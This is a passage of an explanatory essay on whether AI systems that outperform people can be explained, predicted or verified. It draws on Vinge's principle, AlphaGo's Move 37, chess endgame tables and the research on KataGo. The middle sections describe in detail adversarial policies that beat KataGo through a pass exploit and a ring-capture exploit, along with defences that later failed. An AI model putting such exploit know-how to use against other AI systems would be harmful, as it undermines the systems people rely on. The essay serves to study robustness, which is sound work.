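# Must superhuman AI be unexplainable? Explanation, prediction and verification of systems that outperform people

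## The claim that superhuman AI cannot be explained

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people, by some stated measure. The top chess programs, for example, beat every human player. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain the internal workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. One claim, which appears in several forms, is that if a system is superhuman at a task, no person can explain or model its behaviour at that task. If this claim is right, fully explaining such a system would show that it was not superhuman, and it makes little sense to hope for systems that people understand but cannot match.

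Testing the claim requires definitions of "explanation" and "model". An explanation is an account of why a system behaves as it does, in terms a person can follow. It may cover one decision, one mechanism or the whole system. A model of a system is a simpler account of it that predicts its behaviour. The account must be simpler because a second copy of a chess program, run under the same conditions, would predict the first copy's moves without helping its owner understand them.

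### Why the makers of a neural network do not know how it works

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position coded as numbers, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. Programmers choose the layout and the training data but not the weights, which typically start out random. A training procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights. It computes how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

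Training a model does not require a theory of chess or of language, so its makers can print out every weight and still not know what most of them are for. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, makes this point in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* and adds that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that these models were inscrutable "black boxes", though he thinks recent interpretability research has begun to change this.

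A network that plays chess badly can be as hard to understand as one of the same size that plays well, because the same training procedure set the weights of both. The opacity of today's strongest systems is therefore weak evidence that superhuman AI cannot be explained, since it may come more from how people build these systems than from how well they perform.

### A definition, an impossibility or a trend

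The claim that superhuman AI cannot be explained can be read in three ways. It might be a definition, in which "superhuman" means both better than the best people and beyond their ability to explain, which makes the claim true by stipulation. It might be a claim of impossibility, in which "superhuman" refers only to performance and no system that good can be explained. Or it might describe a trend, with exceptions, for more capable systems to be harder to explain. If somebody fully explained one system that outperforms people, that would refute the impossibility claim and be an exception to the trend. It would not affect the definition, because its supporter could stop calling the system superhuman.

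No author seems to have stated the definition outright. The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes fairly close, saying that what makes AI "AI" is that it learns, changes by itself and comes up with ideas that people "can't anticipate". But he is defining AI in general, and his definition concerns prediction rather than explanation.

Some writers whom readers might expect to hold the strict view make more limited claims. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people cannot control advanced AI, defines "unexplainability" in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. This allows full explanations of the other decisions and approximate explanations of all of them. His argument for unexplainability concerns how long an accurate explanation must be. On the podcast Clearer Thinking,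 he defined superintelligence by performance, as being smarter than all humans in every domain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the stated thesis is that we cannot predict what a smarter system will do, which is a claim about prediction rather than explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares's site makes a similar claim about individual moves but explicitly denies that it applies to results, as discussed below in the discussion of prediction.

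Cheng (2026) makes a bolder case for impossibility in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, though the paper is about large language models (LLMs, networks that learn from huge amounts of text) and their "valuable" capabilities, which need not be superhuman. Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain an LLM, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than LLMs. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the abilities LLMs have beyond those of expert systems are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

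Engineers wrote the failed rule sets by hand from what specialists could tell them, so their failure does not show that nobody could extract a better set by studying a trained network. "Human-readable" is also ambiguous. In a text that Mind Matters (2020) carried, Yampolskiy observes that one can in principle convert any AI, including a black-box network, into a large decision tree of "if" statements. The tree would be exactly as strong as the LLM, and a person could read any line of it, but nobody could take in the whole. Cheng nearly concedes this when discussing Cook Ding, the master butcher of the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, saying that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every branch of the butcher's skill, but that nobody could write it in practice. That seems right, but the argument is then about length, and the failure of expert systems does not establish how long is too long.

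Cheng also argues that human language and logic are discrete while a network's workings are continuous, so any description loses something. It does, but an incomplete description can still support good predictions, as when astronomers describe orbits with a few equations and use them to predict eclipses. Cheng worries that we can never be certain whether the lost part is essential. That is a reason for caution about complete explanations, but it is a much weaker thesis than the paper's title. Cheng accepts this for practical purposes and recommends interpretability research as a way to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

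The "alien concepts" described in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) are a better candidate for what would make superhuman AI impossible to explain. A concept here is a pattern in a network's activations that represents something and affects the output. In the paper's account, machines and humans share some concepts, but many of the machine's concepts are not shared, and people might still learn some of those. Alien concepts are the ones that play a causal part in the computation and that people could never grasp. Whether any exist is an open question. The paper's "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that no important ones do, even though people have limited memory, speed and attention compared with future systems.

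*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways to get an AI system that people can understand, each with a drawback. One is to build it from something readable, such as a linear model over a few well-understood features, but such methods may perform worse than deep networks. The other is to keep the inscrutable model and fit a simpler one to it as an explanation, but the explanation then doesn't completely match how the system operates. Both drawbacks are real, but the paper claims only that readable models may perform worse, not that they must. Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, doubts that there is clearly any trade-off between transparency and performance.

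### Turing and Weizenbaum on explaining intelligence away

The idea behind the definition appears in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report the mathematician Alan Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948, before any superhuman program existed. Turing held that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself (Proudfoot quotes the passage in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*). If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

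Turing then described an experiment in which a poor chess player, sitting in a separate room, plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a human operator carries out by hand. The player may find it quite hard to tell which opponent it is, although the operator has the rules on the desk.

Turing was writing about intelligence, and the machine in the experiment plays only a "not very bad" game of chess. He also says that we are not tempted to imagine intelligence where there seems to be little underlying plan, so being unpredictable is not enough. He is describing what tempts us to imagine intelligence, not defining it. In a 1952 radio discussion he declined to define thinking, and remarked that when people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s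 Three Senses of “Emotional”*, takes Turing to mean that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, like beauty, because whether it applies depends partly on how a suitable observer reacts. Even on that reading, the machine's properties matter too. One could also read Turing as merely describing a common prejudice. Neither reading supports the view that explaining a machine makes it worse at chess.

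Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The introduction to *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) says that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and it turns out to be a collection of procedures, each of them comprehensible. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and his explanation makes that possible. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence according to a template that goes with the keyword, and puts the pieces into a stock reply. "It seems that you hate me" can become "What makes you think I hate you". Users didn't take such replies as a sign of ignorance, just as they wouldn't assume that a therapist who says "Tell me about boats"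 knows nothing about boats.

ELIZA is a special case of explaining away, because the explanation showed that users were wrong to think the program understood what they typed. Publishing the source code of a program that wins chess games could not show that it lacks the ability to win, since the wins are on record and anyone can play it again. Weizenbaum's remark therefore applies where the evidence for an ability is an impression rather than a score.

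### Two definitions of "superhuman"

People define superhuman AI by its performance. The research group AI Impacts (2022) calls AI systems superhuman if together they reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition for games, in which a superhuman system outperforms a representative human player in some games and never does worse. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses the word for performance far better than that of the top humans. These definitions differ in the level of performance and the number of tasks they require, but none of them requires that people fail to understand the system.

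The stipulated definition adds "and unexplainable". A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but engineers know exactly how it works, so under this definition it is not superhuman at arithmetic. Some people will accept or even welcome that result, since hardly anyone who worries about superhuman machines has calculators in mind.

If a system must be unexplainable to count as superhuman, a prospective opponent can't learn from the word "superhuman" how well a chess program plays, which is what most people want from it. If "unexplainable" means that nobody has explained the system yet, the program can be superhuman on Monday and lose that status on Tuesday, when someone publishes an explanation, even though it beats the same opponents by the same margin on both days. It could become superhuman again if everybody forgot the explanation. If "unexplainable" means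 that nobody could ever explain the system, Tuesday's explanation shows that the program was never superhuman, though nobody could have known that on Monday.

Keeping "superhuman" and "incomprehensible" separate lets people ask whether the strongest systems are in fact the incomprehensible ones, which the stipulation makes true by definition. The stipulation might still appeal because it distinguishes systems that are beyond us in kind from those that are merely fast, but the word "incomprehensible" already does that.

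### Measuring it

The performance definition also has difficulties. Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. This is an objection to claims of superhuman intelligence in general, but not to the claim that a system is superhuman at chess. It is a good reason to name the task and the measure every time. Even then there are choices to make, such as whether "the best people" means the best now living or the best ever, and how much time and money each side may spend.

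Manheim raises a problem that remains even after the task is stated. In 1970 one could have evaluated a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. This would have worked for decades but started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Chess programs can still be measured because they can play one another. Medicine has no such contest. If a system flags a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, its answer will be scored as wrong unless someone checks the patient a year later. If it recommends a treatment that doctors disagree with, they will probably not use it, and nobody will find out whether it was better.

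This is awkward for the formal definition in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, which also requires that human experts not judge the system's strategy to be below average. Experts might well judge it that way if the strategy were good enough. It is more awkward for the stipulated definition. When no outcome settles the matter, people can only judge the output itself, and if they cannot follow it, they cannot tell whether it is brilliant or wrong. A system could then meet the "unexplainable" half of the definition without anyone being able to show that it met the other half.

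If a chess program's moves keep winning, they are good moves and not noise, whether or not anyone ever works out why. Some people reverse the stipulation and say that an output nobody could ever follow, given any amount of time and teaching, should not count as intelligent at all. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no colleague could ever follow has not produced a superior proof. This repeats the stipulation's mistake of making an ability depend on whether other people can understand it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) takes a related but milder position, which is reasonable. The paper is about open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. If people can no longer learn from what a system produces, it stops being open-ended for them, and the paper counts that as a loss of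 usefulness as well as of safety.

### Five things that "explain or model" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating several things a person might want to do with a system. They are fairly easy to tell apart in chess.

Predicting a program's actions in a game means saying beforehand which moves it will play, while predicting the outcome means saying how the game will end. According to Vinge's principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, we cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be as capable as the agent. Predicting the outcome can be easy. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17, whose moves against us we cannot predict, although we can predict that it will win. The page argues that as AI systems that act in the world get smarter,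 their exact actions should likewise become harder to predict and their success easier. Yampolskiy (Mind Matters, 2019) also allows that we may learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty without being able to predict all the steps.

A single decision can be explained after it is made. A chess commentator who would never have found a move can often say what it threatens once it has been played. Manheim notes in a short forum post that people can watch the games of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and mostly see what it is doing. Manheim is less sure about Go, where a celebrated move by the program AlphaGo may have been beyond expert understanding or may just have belonged to a style that people have since learned. Manheim suspects that whether people can understand a superhuman system's decisions depends on the domain.

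Explaining the whole mechanism requires much more, and people disagree about whether such an explanation is worth having. Bryson thinks an account of what every weight does would be useless, since auditors check a bank's accounts without asking for a map of its employees' synapses. Bryson prefers records of what the developers did, logs of what the system did, and experiments on the inputs, such as checking whether a loan application would have succeeded if the applicant had been a little older. These help hold companies responsible, which is Bryson's aim, but they would be less useful to someone who fears that a system behaves well only while people are testing it. A full explanation also does not always make prediction easy. Anyone who knows long multiplication can explain what a calculator computes, but would still need several minutes with a pencil to predict its answer for two ten-digit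 numbers.

The remaining item, verification, means establishing that an output or a system meets a stated requirement, whether or not anyone understands how it came about. Yampolskiy merges this with explanation in his text on Mind Matters, where he describes an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. In his example, a chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof shows that the sacrifice was right, but it may not explain why the program chose it. The program might have picked the move because the position resembled others in which giving up the queen had worked. Conversely, an accurate account of why a program blundered explains the decision without showing that it was correct.

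Anyone who claims that people cannot explain or model a superhuman system therefore has to specify which of these five things people cannot do. The claim that people can do none of them is already false for chess, where a beginner can predict the winner and check that the king is mated.

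## Deep Blue and KataGo: predicting a player stronger than oneself

The best argument that people cannot model a superhuman system is about predicting its exact moves. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could make that move yourself, and so play chess as well as Deep Blue. Therefore, if Deep Blue plays better than any person, no person can predict its moves.

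The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only correct prediction in every position that matters. A club player can predict a forced move, such as the only legal way out of check, without becoming as good as Deep Blue, because the other moves decide the game. So nobody can predict all of the moves, but people may be able to predict many of them.

### From Vinge to "Vingean uncertainty"

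Vinge encountered the problem as a science fiction writer. In *True Names and Other Dangers* he recalls that he never wrote the "important" story, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Authors cannot write out the thoughts of a character cleverer than themselves. From this Vinge drew the very broad conclusion that once such minds exist, the world "will pass beyond our understanding".

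Yudkowsky's version, Vinge's principle, is much narrower because it concerns only exact moves. *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky used to set out ideas about advanced AI, also restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid", but the surer we become that the program is strong, the surer we are that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination of less certainty about the moves and more certainty about the result Vingean uncertainty.

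A reader of the Arbital page objects, correctly in principle, that one could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. Anyone with that much time could also use the calculations to play as well as Deep Blue, so predicting and playing well still go together. Under an ordinary chess clock, that much extra speed makes Deep Blue better at chess than people, though the reader suspects it is merely faster.

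### RandomBlue

Yudkowsky illustrates Vingean uncertainty with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If you give a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well expect to beat RandomBlue.

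Suppose two moves look equally good to you, but one wins and the other loses. You give each a 50% chance of being Deep Blue's move. Deep Blue calculates far enough to tell them apart and plays the winning one, while RandomBlue chooses between them at random. If a game contains 40 such choices and a single error loses it, Deep Blue gets through all of them, and RandomBlue does so about once in a trillion games.

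More generally, let p(m) be the probability you give to a move m, and w(m) the chance of winning after that move, given the same standard of play from then on. RandomBlue's chance of winning is the average of w(m) over all the legal moves, weighted by p(m). If Deep Blue's calculations are right, it gets the largest w(m), which is never below that average. You spread your probabilities over several moves because you don't know which one has the largest w(m). But you do know that Deep Blue will choose it, and a list of probabilities for the moves leaves that out.

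Your forecast of Deep Blue's moves can be poor and still be well calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, the moves you rate at 5% will happen 5% of the time. RandomBlue would then play like someone who knows only the rules, but you would be just as sure as before that Deep Blue will win. At the other extreme, if you could calculate Deep Blue's move exactly, you would give it 100%, and RandomBlue would become as strong as Deep Blue. So RandomBlue's strength depends on how well you can predict Deep Blue's moves, as in the original argument.

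If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely because it looked bad, the move probably is bad, but if Deep Blue makes such a move, the most likely explanation is that the move is better than you thought.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out only predicting exact moves in advance without a machine's help, so it is compatible with knowing how the program works. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it looked ahead through possible continuations, estimated how good the resulting positions were and picked the move with the best estimate. The creators of the Go program AlphaGo also knew how they had built and trained it, although one of them says in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that AlphaGo consists of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to students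 in a Cornell class on the subject, and basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program".

The argument is also compatible with explaining a move afterwards, as chess commentators do. Explaining a move is usually easier than predicting it, just as checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, because the commentator already knows which of the dozens of legal moves was played and only needs to work out what it does.

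The principle does not hold in very simple games. An attentive child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect program is not superhuman, and the child can predict that it will take the winning square. This exception doesn't extend far. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) describes a program that proves the result of perfect play on small Go boards, under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position. The proofs get roughly ten times larger for every two or three points added to the board. A six-by-six board is still too large to solve, and the standard board has 361 points. Even on a solved board, the exception applies only if people can play the solution themselves.

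Parts of a large game can still be simple enough to solve, though. Go players practise on "life-and-death" problems, in which they work out whether a group of stones can survive an attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such problems, set on a full-size board, that programs solved completely. The programs could ignore the parts of the board that did not affect the group's survival. A superhuman player's moves may therefore be predictable in one corner of the board even when the rest of its play is not.

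Yudkowsky also has a stronger idea that would threaten explanation as well. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot imagine or search through all of its options, so it can do things nobody thought of. Any superhuman player of a rich game is like this. "Strong" uncontainability means that people also do not know all the rules of the domain, and might not recognise the AI's solution even if told about it in advance. Arbital compares this to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

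That person would probably not recognise the blueprint as a plan for cooling a room. But they could feel the cold air once the machine was running, and a patient teacher could explain how a compressed gas cools as it expands. So even strong uncontainability concerns what people can recognise beforehand with their existing knowledge, and does not rule out learning the missing rules later. It does not arise in Go and chess, since people know all the rules and can see who has won.

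### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, by four games to one. Google DeepMind had built AlphaGo by training it on thousands of games between experts and then having it play against different versions of itself.

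The 37th move of the second game surprised nearly everyone watching. AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. According to *Move 37*, a web page about the game, players were traditionally taught that a stone on the fifth line is too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence over the centre. Dean reports that DeepMind's engineers examined the program afterwards and put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and later lost the game.

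The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. But the people watching had no better forecast, so the move would have surprised them about as much as that figure suggests. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating live, thought it was a mistake, which would have been the right reaction to a surprising move by RandomBlue. Lee came to treat the surprise as evidence of strength, and said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

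AlphaGo's builders could not have worked out Move 37 from the program's design. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value by playing against itself, since human games would have taught it that the move was bad. Training involves a lot of chance, so a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way on the same human games, might never have tried such moves and so never have learned that they can be good.

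Explaining the move went much better than predicting it. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reports that six months after the match DeepMind published commentaries on all five games by three professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, who could also consult AlphaGo's own assessments of the positions. Players usually explain that the stone gives up territory along the edge in exchange for influence over the centre, and that older teaching made this exchange seem worse than it is. Any serious player can follow this explanation, and could have followed it in 2015, before the match, if somebody had thought of it.

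Some evidence suggests that the professionals did not just make up a reason for the move after the event. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the position through KataGo, a later program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's training resembles AlphaGo's, so its agreement is not fully independent evidence, but it makes a lucky blunder unlikely. Human play has also improved since professionals began to break with the traditional strategies, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which suggests that they learned something real about the game. The professionals explained why the move is good, but this may not be a faithful explanation of why AlphaGo chose it, because nobody has shown that its networks computed anything like "territory in exchange for influence".

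### The ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses the network to look ahead, and each position it examines counts as one "visit". With 4,096 visits a move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

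Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This "adversary" started with random weights and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. A normal Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent plays as it does. The adversary instead ran KataGo's network to find out what KataGo would play. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, each time the adversary was winning often enough.

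The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits a move. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home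 computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This adversary is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins against KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo's network gets wrong.

One machine predicting another with the help of a copy does not by itself give anybody a simpler account of KataGo. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's method by studying records of its games, and used it without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program unconnected to the researchers. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anybody, human or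 machine. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs.

Pelrine had a short rule for predicting what KataGo would do, which its users had lacked since its release in 2019. If KataGo's stones form a ring, it will not respond to the danger until it is too late. The rule does not explain why. To begin to find out, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few differed sharply in the 26th. A version of KataGo with some training against the attack differed from the older version in much the same places. This suggests where the mistake arises, but not what the network is computing there.

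### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting program and two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. A convolutional network processes the board in small overlapping patches, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly.

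Each defence worked well against the attacks that the program had met in training, and each failed against new ones:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on both of those attacks | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
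| After nine rounds of attack and defence | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | the same ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained attack in the table almost stopped working once the defended program searched more, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the adversary with the 81% win rate still took less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat, and Pelrine carried out several of the new attacks by hand.

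The transformer result counts against Wu's suggestion that convolutions are to blame, though the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the transformer program as just short of superhuman. A reader of *Beyond the Board* who had also blamed convolutions withdrew the guess after seeing the result. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training process, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does. So people could predict and exploit this mistake for more than a year while their best explanation of it was probably wrong.

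The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises two possibilities about how many such mistakes exist: KataGo may have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs that training could remove, or it may have so many errors that attackers can always find another. The evidence since then falls between the two. Most of the attacks that work reliably are variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and defend against all of them about equally easily, but a program trained on some of them does not learn to handle the rest. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, does not involve rings.

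The flaw was still in the news in 2026. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports a livestream in which Ke Jie, the eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". They make messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly wears down, even when it starts with a nine-stone handicap in its favour. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then. Nobody has tested that claim, and a livestream remark is weaker evidence than Pelrine's games, but the nine-stone handicap is consistent with what Pelrine did.

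### Did anyone model KataGo?

Someone who holds that people cannot model a superhuman system can correctly reply that KataGo is not superhuman at judging rings. Amateurs judge those positions better than it does, so they can predict what it will do there. KataGo is therefore not a counterexample to Vinge's principle. Pelrine could predict the mistake because he would not have made it himself, and nothing suggests that he could predict KataGo's moves in an ordinary game.

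The forum post goes further and concludes that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because people beat the strongest ones. That depends on the measure. KataGo is not "better than the best people" if that means no person can find a way to win, but it easily is if that means better results in ordinary games, as a match in July 2026 confirmed. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. He lost the first game badly and won the other two. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success.

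The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing normal Go, while an amateur could give an earlier version nine stones and win by using the ring. The versions and conditions differed, but the gap is very large. KataGo is superhuman at Go by the ordinary measure, yet a person modelled part of its play well enough to beat it. This refutes the claim that people cannot model a superhuman system's behaviour at all. A defender of the claim could narrow the task to exclude every position in which people can predict KataGo. But KataGo would then count as superhuman only where nobody can predict it, which would make the claim true by definition again.

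KataGo's losses in these games also show that the stronger player's victory can't always be predicted, though Vinge's principle seemed to leave that prediction safe. A forecast based on KataGo's record would have made its win nearly certain, as did its own network's estimate until just before the end. Such a forecast assumes that the stronger player's unexpected moves are good ones. Arbital calls a system "efficient" if it never makes a mistake that people can predict. KataGo is far stronger than people on average, but it is not efficient in this sense.

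The assumption may even have helped hide the flaw. The Guangzhou newspaper notes that when a program starts a fight, or leaves one of its own unsettled groups alone, its opponent can be almost sure that it has an answer ready, and so avoids the fight. This is Vingean reasoning, and against KataGo it is nearly always sound. But when KataGo neglects a threatened ring, it also looks as if it has an answer ready. This might be part of why thousands of people played against the program and studied with it for about three years without anyone trying to capture such a ring.

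## Chess endgame tables: perfect play that experts could not follow

KataGo is hard to explain because nobody chose the numbers in its network. By contrast, a programmer can explain in a few minutes how to make an endgame table, a database of the perfect move for every position with a given small set of chess pieces. Yet moves from these tables have baffled some of the best players in the world.

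### Working backwards from checkmate

Suppose White has a king and a rook, and Black has only a king. Chess players name each square by a letter for its column, from a to h, and a number for its row, from 1 to 8. The computer lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It then finds the positions in which Black is already checkmated and labels them 0. From there it works backwards, as in these four positions:

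| Label | To move | White king | White rook | Black king | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | b6 | c8 | a8 | Black is checkmated |
| 1 | White | b6 | c1 | a8 | The rook can go to c8, which gives checkmate |
| 2 | Black | b6 | c1 | b8 | Black's only legal move is to a8, which leads to the position labelled 1 |
| 3 | White | b6 | c2 | b8 | The rook can go to c1, which leads to the position labelled 2 |

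The computer finds the positions labelled 1 by taking back one White move from each position labelled 0. Black will avoid checkmate if possible, so a position with Black to move gets a 2 only if every legal move leads to a position labelled 1. The position in the third row of the table would not get a 2 if the rook stood on h1 instead of c1, because Black's king could also go to c8, where White has no immediate checkmate.

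The computer keeps alternating in this way, labelling a position with White to move if at least one move leads to a labelled position, and a position with Black to move if every move does. When it can label no more positions, the labelled ones are exactly those in which White can force a win.

To play from the table, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to. It picks the move with the lowest label if it is winning and the highest if it is losing. In the last row of the example, it moves the rook one square down its column. The move threatens nothing, but Black cannot pass and has to step into the corner. Chess players call this zugzwang, and anyone who knows the rules can follow the explanation.

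Ken Thompson, the Bell Labs computer scientist behind Unix, built a table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. According to *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018), it covered 1.9 million positions and took half a day to compute on a mainframe. About 90% of the positions are wins for the queen, and the longest win takes 31 moves, counting only the moves of the player with the queen. Thompson's tables count the moves until checkmate or a decisive capture, such as taking the rook, after which the win is easy. Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* calls this measure "depth to conversion".

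Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64⁴ ways, or about 17 million, and treating rotations and reflections of the board as equivalent divides this by roughly eight. *NOTES ON QUEEN AND KING vs. ROOK AND KING* (1980) does this calculation and arrives at a table of about two million entries of six bits each. That is about 1.5 megabytes, less than one photograph from a modern phone. The same note also says that searching forwards apparently won't work, because there are too many possible continuations.

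Each label follows from lower labels, so the whole table is a proof that its play is perfect, provided the program has no bugs. Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, led a project that built its own table for a larger ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) write in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to check such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. When they moved their software to a different kind of computer, they found discrepancies that took five months to fix.

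### Walter Browne's two games

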